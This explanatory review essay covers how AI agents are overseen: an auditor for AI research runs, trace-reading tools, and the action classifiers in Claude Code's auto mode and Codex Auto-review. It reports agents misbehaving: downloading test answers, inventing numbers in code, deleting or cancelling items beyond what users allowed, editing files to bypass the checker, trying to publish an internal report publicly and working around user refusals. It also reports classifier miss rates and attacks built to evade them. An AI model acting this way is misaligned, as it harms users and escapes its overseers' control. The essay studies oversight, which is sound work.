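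Checking a run after it finishes is too late to prevent an action the user can't undo. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight while the agent was still working. The 48 participants supervised agents on live websites, and the study compared four strategies that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person took part. Some strategies were built around a plan.

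The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Agents took such actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much with stopping or correcting a problematic action once it was visible.

Both effects matter for the final result. If a problematic action occurs in a share *e* of runs and the user corrects a share *i* of those, the share of runs left with an uncorrected problem is

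*e*(1 − *i*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 40% and *i* is 50%, so that 20% of runs end with a problem. A plan that halves *e* would cut this to 10%, even if people got no better at intervening. Without a plan, people would have to correct 75% of the problems instead of 50% to get the same result. Because it has proved hard to make people better at spotting errors, prevention looks more promising where it is possible.

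A plan can't prevent every problem, so someone still has to notice problems as they arise. In the aquarium task, "find the youth price" was a good step, and the trouble began when the agent could not find the price.

In Chen and colleagues' study, whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could tell that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in how much people trusted the agent, and these differences varied with the situation.

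Magentic-UI's action guard solves part of this problem. It stops the agent before an irreversible action, but it does not look for mistakes in the earlier work. If the charity's manager sees only "Send the thank-you emails?", she can stop the agent but has no reason to. If the prompt also shows that the agent deleted eleven of one donor's twelve gifts as duplicates, she knows what to check before she answers.

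## DiscoveryAgent: an auditor for research done by AI

A summary or an approval prompt shows only what its designer expected the user to need. After a long research project, readers have questions that no designer can foresee, and the record is too long to read in full. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present a system with one agent that analyses scientific data and a second, the auditor, that answers questions about the first agent's work. They used the system to classify stars, predict the effects of mutations in proteins and study the cost of home insurance in Florida, among other things.

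### How the system stores its work

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. A language model called the director breaks the test into *queries* and sends each one to a helper agent, which writes and runs code or searches the web. The helper returns a short report, and the director uses it to choose the next query. At the end of the round, the system adds the findings to a running memory. A scientist can then choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or let the system pick one. The insurance study took seven rounds and 160 queries.

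After every query, the system saves a *checkpoint* with the agents' conversations, the results so far, the settings and a readable version of the query and its answer. It also keeps the code, data and figures in Git, a program that stores every earlier version of files, and labels each version with its round and query. Someone who doubts a number in the final report can find the query that produced it and see the code as it was then. They can also return the project to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there.

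With checkpoints like these, the charity's manager could compare the donation file before and after step 2, correct the mistake and rerun the task from that point.

### What the auditor does

The auditor is a coding agent with access to the checkpoints and the code. A scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis, where the code implements a given method, or what evidence a claim is based on. The auditor can start from a round's summary and open the individual queries, code and output only where it needs them.

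DiscoveryAgent has two versions. One can search and read files but can't edit them or use the web, so its answers are based on what the agent it is auditing left behind. The other can also write and run code in a separate folder, so it can repeat an analysis or try a different one without changing the original.

Rerunning an analysis can expose a weakness that reading the report would not reveal. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had found that one class of genes was unusually rich in possible drug targets. The scientists had the auditor repeat the analysis and adjust for how thoroughly each gene had already been studied. The link weakened, and only the part about small-molecule drugs held up. Another audit undermined the conclusion of a whole round by showing that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so that every gene starting with "CD" counted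 as related.

### Finding altered claims without a person

Queen and colleagues first tested auditors in isolation. They used traces from three systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars by how their brightness varies. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (an AI research system), and a coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue.

1. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report.
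2. They altered 25 of the claims, for example by improving a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. They did this five times for each system, with a different selection each time.
3. An auditor received the 50 claims and the trace, and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a flag.

The auditor had the same tools and settings for all three traces. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

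F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, F1 was 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trace, or just under two mistakes per 50 claims, counting both misses and false alarms. Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, came close to that score on the same trace. Scores on the other two systems' traces were lower, and they dropped further with the weaker models.

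Without any trace, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, but the auditor wasn't necessarily worse than chance, because F1 is low for any auditor that flags few claims. One that correctly flagged four altered claims and nothing else would score 0.28. The low scores do show that a well-written report alone gives even a strong model little evidence of which claims were altered.

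Half of the claims in this test were false, far more than one would hope to find in real research. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one of the 25 others would have a precision of 96%. If only 5% of claims were false, the same auditor's precision would be 56%.

The test also measures whether claims match the trace, not whether they are true. An auditor could mark the charity agent's claim that it "removed 11 duplicate rows" as supported because the log shows 11 deleted rows, even if those rows weren't duplicates.

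### Why auditors miss scattered evidence

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses show that the way a trace is organised can affect whether an audit catches an error. For example, Kosmos had measurements through one of the colour filters for 44.3% of the stars, and the altered claim raised this to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change. The dataset summary did not give the figure and only referred to another file that did.

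The coding agent had originally warned in its report that it used the same data to choose its model and to measure the model's final performance, which tends to make a result look better than it is. The altered report left the warning out, and all three audits missed the omission. The evidence was still in the trace, but it was spread over separate experiments, and no single record linked them.

The three systems made different claims, so the alterations may have been harder to spot in some reports than in others. To check this, Queen and colleagues had language models rate the difficulty of each alteration without telling them which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among alterations of similar difficulty. But the traces also differed in content, because each system had done its own research. Storing a single run in two ways and giving both versions to the same auditor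 would be a better test of organisation.

Another way to keep evidence together is to link each number to its source when an agent first reports it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Such a ledger would make the altered filter figure easy to catch, but it would not help with the missing warning, which leaves no number to look up.

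### Eight reviewers and one hour

For the test with people, Queen and colleagues generated a research paper from an unfinished run of the protein study. Language models proposed 75 errors to insert. The researchers dropped duplicates, easy errors and errors that nobody could reasonably find in the time available, which left 36.

The researchers randomly divided eight reviewers into two groups of four and gave everyone the same paper and code. One group also had the checkpoints and the read-only auditor. The other could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. Reviewers timed themselves and had an hour to list the errors they found. A language model that was not told who was in which group matched the findings to the seeded errors, and the researchers settled two unclear cases by hand.

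| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Seeded errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a seeded error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Other findings | 20 | 19 |

According to the paper's abstract, scientists with the auditor found "14x more valid errors", which is 3.50 divided by 0.25. The factor of nine in the introduction is the ratio between the shares of findings that matched a seeded error, 42.4% and 4.8%. The group without the auditor found one seeded error. If it had found two, the ratios would have been 7 and about 4.5.

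In absolute terms, reviewers with the auditor each found about three more of the 36 seeded errors, a useful gain for an hour's work, but they still missed 90% of them. The two groups reported almost the same number of other findings. The scoring did not establish whether these were real faults in an AI-written paper or false alarms, so the study can't show whether the auditor made reviewers' reports more reliable overall.

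Four people per group is also very few. There are only 70 ways to assign four of eight people to the auditor, so even the clearest possible result, with everyone in one group beating everyone in the other, would happen by chance once in 35 times.

The larger problem is that the groups differed in more than whether they had the auditor. One group also had the checkpoints, and some of the seeded errors may have contradicted only the agent's logs, which the other group could not see. The ban on AI tools also makes the comparison less realistic, since many reviewers would now give the paper and code to an ordinary coding agent. A follow-up study would need a group with such an agent and a group that reads the checkpoints by hand.

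The study also didn't test the auditor alone on the same paper. In the machine-only test, the best auditor caught nearly all the altered claims, whereas reviewers who could question an auditor found a tenth of the seeded errors. The tasks were very different, because the machine received a list of claims to check and half of them were false. But the gap may also partly reflect how people used the auditor, since in a conversation it investigates what the reviewer thinks to ask about. It might work better to have the auditor check every claim first and then show the reviewer the ones it flagged.

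### A withdrawn claim and a forbidden download

Reviewers who question an auditor can also be misled by it, and Queen and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted a false accusation. In one case they describe, the auditor flagged a statistical inconsistency in the paper it was auditing, and the reviewer objected, pointing to a figure that supported the paper. The auditor then explained that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim.

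The exchange worked as it should, but it depended on a reviewer who knew enough to object. Language models sometimes give way to a confident user, so a withdrawal alone doesn't prove the objection was right, but here the figure provided independent evidence.

In the protein study, DiscoveryAgent had to predict the effects of mutations without seeing the test data. The auditor made its most valuable discovery when it traced some stored predictions back to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint at the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the files more strictly and restarted from round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data.

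The final score would not have revealed the problem, because a model that has seen the answers just looks like a good model. Kosmos also retrieved test answers from the internet during this task, and the researchers excluded its result. They used the auditor to confirm that the later rounds were clean, and it could have missed a case, but blocking the addresses gives some protection that doesn't depend on the auditor.

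### Errors that nobody planted

Recall is easy to measure when errors are seeded, and language models' recall has improved rapidly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the seeded errors. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single seeded error. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year.

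False alarms are harder to study, because someone has to decide whether each flag on a real paper is right. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) reports in *In defense of astrophysics* that an astrophysicist looked at a few of these reported errors in papers he knew. The first item on the list was a claim that simulations matched observations. He thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and did not consider it an error.

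Durrett concludes that many of the 872 flagged errors were the AI's own mistakes and that people spent their time correcting them. The astrophysicist examined too few to show what share were false, but at half an hour per flag, an expert would need 436 hours to check the whole list. A trace can show whether a number was altered but not whether a claim is too generous, so an auditor should keep these two kinds of flag separate.

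### Reading thousands of traces

Language models can also search a large collection of traces for behaviour that nobody would notice in a single run. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helps users turn a description of a behaviour, such as "cheating", into a detailed rule, called a rubric, that a language model can apply to every trace. Users can also label individual runs. A newer version, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim, so readers can check the claims.

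The best-documented use of Docent is in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used Docent with GPT-5 to inspect 2,184 traces from four of the benchmarks. Experts needed 27 minutes per run to label Who&When. At that rate, people would have taken nearly 1,000 hours to read the 2,184 traces.

The inspection uncovered several kinds of problem that a benchmark score conceals:

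- In eight cases, a web agent came across the answer to its task online, either in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper.
- Some agents that could not get a scientific program to run wrote plausible numbers into the code instead.
- Agents booking flights charged the wrong credit card. One customer with a budget of $1,000 paid $2,010.
- An official version of the airline agent had examples from the test itself in its instructions. The researchers had already spent $1,000 on runs with it and had to discard the results.

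People checked the flags by reading 116 flagged runs, covering one rubric on each of three benchmarks. Precision was 87%, 94% and 100%. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall, because finding missed cases would have meant reading long, unflagged traces.

A correct flag can also be useless for deciding what to read. The table shows how often some behaviours appeared in failed and successful runs. On SciCode, a run counts as successful if the agent solved at least one part of the task.

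| Behaviour | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | AssistantBench (web research) | 67% | 45% |
| Broke an instruction | CORE-Bench (reproducing studies) | 63% | 28% |
| Met an obstacle it could not remove | CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |
| Made an error when using a tool | SciCode (scientific programming) | 98% | 100% |

Nearly every SciCode run contained a tool error, so if these errors were flagged, a person would have to review almost every run. On CORE-Bench, an agent violating an instruction is a better reason to review its run, though this also happened in more than a quarter of successful runs.

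The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Kapoor and colleagues do not give a separate cost for reading the traces, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that language model companies charge by. If the inspected traces were of average length, they contained about 250 million tokens. Not counting its answers, GPT-5 would have cost about $300 at the time to read them once, and just under $2,000 to read them separately for each of six rubrics. The true cost of reading may be lower, because the token count includes text that agents sent to the model again at every step.

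Government evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use similar tools to help find and fix cases of cheating in their tests, as *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. Reading traces can also show that a model is not to blame for a low score. In an example from 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than its predecessor on a programming benchmark. Docent traced the drop to time limits that the instructions never mentioned, which the newer model exceeded in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%.

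## Claude Code's auto mode: a machine check in place of approval prompts

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checks actions before they run, whereas DiscoveryAgent's auditor looks for mistakes after an agent has made them. People see few of auto mode's decisions.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would leave these decisions to a language model unless the user had chosen another setting. At the end of October, Anthropic extended this default to most Claude apps on the same plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from Claude Code version 2.1.283.

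The main reason for the change was *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many prompts. Users approved 97% of prompts. Most actions are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users had stopped checking altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

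Developers describe the same habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

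### What the classifier sees and blocks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version, from March 2026. Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three groups:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check.
- Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. This group includes commands to the operating system, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

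The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Because the explanations are hidden, the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The checker in Microsoft's third study, by contrast, accepted whatever the agent reported. Hiding the results keeps hostile instructions on web pages from reaching the classifier. A separate filter looks for those instructions.

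The drawback is that the classifier lacks some of the evidence. If the agent wants to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. An action that breaks a rule can still go ahead if the user has authorised it, but a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier should never allow the agent to send code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks.

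The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning at length. Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
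| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, not whether it is correct, so it would probably miss the mistake in the charity's task. If the agent deletes the eleven gifts by editing a file in the project folder, the classifier does not check the deletion. The classifier would probably also allow the agent to send the emails, because the manager asked for that.

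### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of working around the block. The agent usually finds another way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

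Auto mode sends flags to the agent first, whereas the DeepMind experiment sent doubtful items to people, so auto mode can work even with low precision. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates in the table, the classifier would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks would be false alarms. A person who had to answer all 48 might soon stop reading them, but an agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm.

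The rule for returning control counts blocks without weighing how serious they are, so a blocked attempt to delete a database counts the same as a harmless command blocked by mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty blocks.

Users may also not know what the agent does after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are forbidding one action or a whole approach.

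### One dangerous command among the prompts

To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

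The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The full table can be calculated from the reported counts.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the person, the two together would have stopped

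937 + 6 = 943

commands, or 89.6%. Adding the reviewers therefore raises the catch by only 0.6 percentage points. They stopped 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of its 116 misses, not 6.

Using the classifier only to choose which prompts people see would have been much worse than having it block the commands. If the testers had answered the 937 flagged prompts as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137 of the commands. People might respond better to a rare prompt that explains the danger, but the experiment did not test this.

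The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

The results are weaker evidence about people's oversight in general. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. The experiment also used only one kind of error, a clearly dangerous command. Such commands are easier to recognise than a wrong assumption about "last year", and a classifier built to block them should do well on them.

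The comparison leaves out false alarms as well. A checker that blocked every action would have scored 100%.

Most importantly, the testers got no help in choosing where to look. The dangerous prompt looked like all the others, so they had to check every one. The test does not measure how well they would do if they were given a few flagged actions and the evidence for each.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from hostile instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

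### Plans, prompts and real sessions

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts for single actions. This suggests that they look more closely at plans, possibly because plans come up less often and involve choices that users care about. The gap doesn't show that people find a larger share of the errors in plans, because a user who rejects a plan may just want something different, and users have no reason to reject most single actions.

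Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These sessions involved real work, but users chose which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the dangerous work, and some of the difference in harm will come from that rather than from the quality of the checks.

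The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen it. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had used. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

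### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The first independent test produced a much worse result. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches (separate versions of a program's code). Each request had a list of items the agent was allowed to change, and these were among similar items it had to leave alone.

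In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Other jobs have similar names but belong to a colleague or to a different ticket. Across all the tasks, the agent made or attempted 253 changes. A language model judged them against the lists, and a person agreed with 44 of 50 of its judgments.

| Actions | Overreaching actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
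| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Part of the 81% comes from the rule that edits in the project folder need no check. In the test, this folder held the files listing the jobs and stored items. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list directly, and the classifier never checked the change.

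The classifier still missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did check, far more than the 17% in Anthropic's March test or the 11% in its later experiment. This is probably because the actions looked ordinary. For example, a command to delete an old branch doesn't show that the branch belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues stress that their test and Anthropic's measure different things, so neither result contradicts the other. Anthropic's announcement of the trial version, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

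Some of the limits were also impossible to know. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results the agent had seen. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but did not say to delete only the user's own.

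Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Overreaching actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

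Stating the limits reduced both kinds of mistake. Stronger models did not reliably help when the limits were missing. The checkers were also inconsistent. In three passes over the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

Knowing the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. Agents given the limits from the start proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs. This strongly supports setting the limits before the work begins, but the added sentences stating them came from the test's answer key, so they were always complete. A real user may forget a limit, just as a user of VeriPlan may forget a rule.

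### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that handles approvals in place of the user. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and websites it can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). Claude Code's auto mode decides what to check mainly by the type of action, whereas Codex decides by where the action would have its effect.

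OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it checks, slightly more than Claude Code's users do. The approval rate matters less than whether the rejected requests are the dangerous ones.

Codex's reviewer can read shortened versions of the results that Claude Code's classifier never receives, and it can look things up itself. It still had a high miss rate in Yang and colleagues' test. The comparison with Claude Code is not quite fair, because each checker judged its own agent's actions, and Codex proposed 84 overreaching actions while Claude Code proposed 24.

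Codex's reviewer also makes a different kind of mistake, which is to approve actions that it has correctly identified as not permitted by the user. It rates each action separately for authorisation and risk. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 overreaching actions a low rating for authorisation. But it approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium risk, usually because the damage would be small or easy to undo.

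Anthropic compared how well the two products resist attacks by outsiders. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide harmful instructions in material that the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode accounts for little of this difference, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without it.

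### Whether people lose the ability to oversee agents

Approving fewer actions gives people less practice at judging them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current designs weaken the skills people need for oversight. Constant prompts exhaust their attention. Automation leaves them with less practice and less knowledge of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when a rare, difficult case arises. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983.

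They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything may teach the agent to write plans that are easy to skim and accept. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that when a system learns a user's preferences, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

Auto mode reduces the first problem but could make the second worse. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row several hours into a run, the user has to judge the next action without having followed the work.

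Anthropic's experiment and Salerno and colleagues' survey support the claim about fatigue, but the evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' own accounts and research on other kinds of AI use and automation, including an early study of people writing essays with language models. None of this shows whether a developer who uses auto mode for a year becomes worse at recognising a dangerous command.

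One could reply that people give more thought to questions that come up rarely. The high rejection rate for plans fits this, as does Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But the rejection rate is a weak comparison, and the survey finding is self-reported.

The closest direct test gives the reply little support. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven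 that overreached. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | User set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model flagged every overreaching action, and 70% of its flags were correct, yet people who saw only the flagged actions still approved nearly half of the overreaching ones. They blocked slightly fewer than people who saw every prompt, though this difference could easily be chance. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but that may be because the harmless actions the model had removed were quicker to judge.

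Setting rules didn't help either. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was running, and then they approved most of the overreaching actions.

The session was too short to show whether rarer prompts would help someone who has worked with an agent all day. Some participants may also have wanted the extra actions. The prompts used the same wording in every group and gave no reason for the model's concern, so flags with evidence might have worked better. Participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because Yan's prompts were in plain language and more than a third of the actions were overreaching.

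The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include automatic checks of things that need no human judgement, which is close to what auto mode does. They do not propose going back to approving everything by hand, but they do want companies to plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them, and to have people regularly do some of the work without AI. Anthropic's experiment planted one error per person. Repeating it over several months, with some people using auto mode and others approving by hand, would show whether auto mode weakens people's ability to spot dangerous commands.
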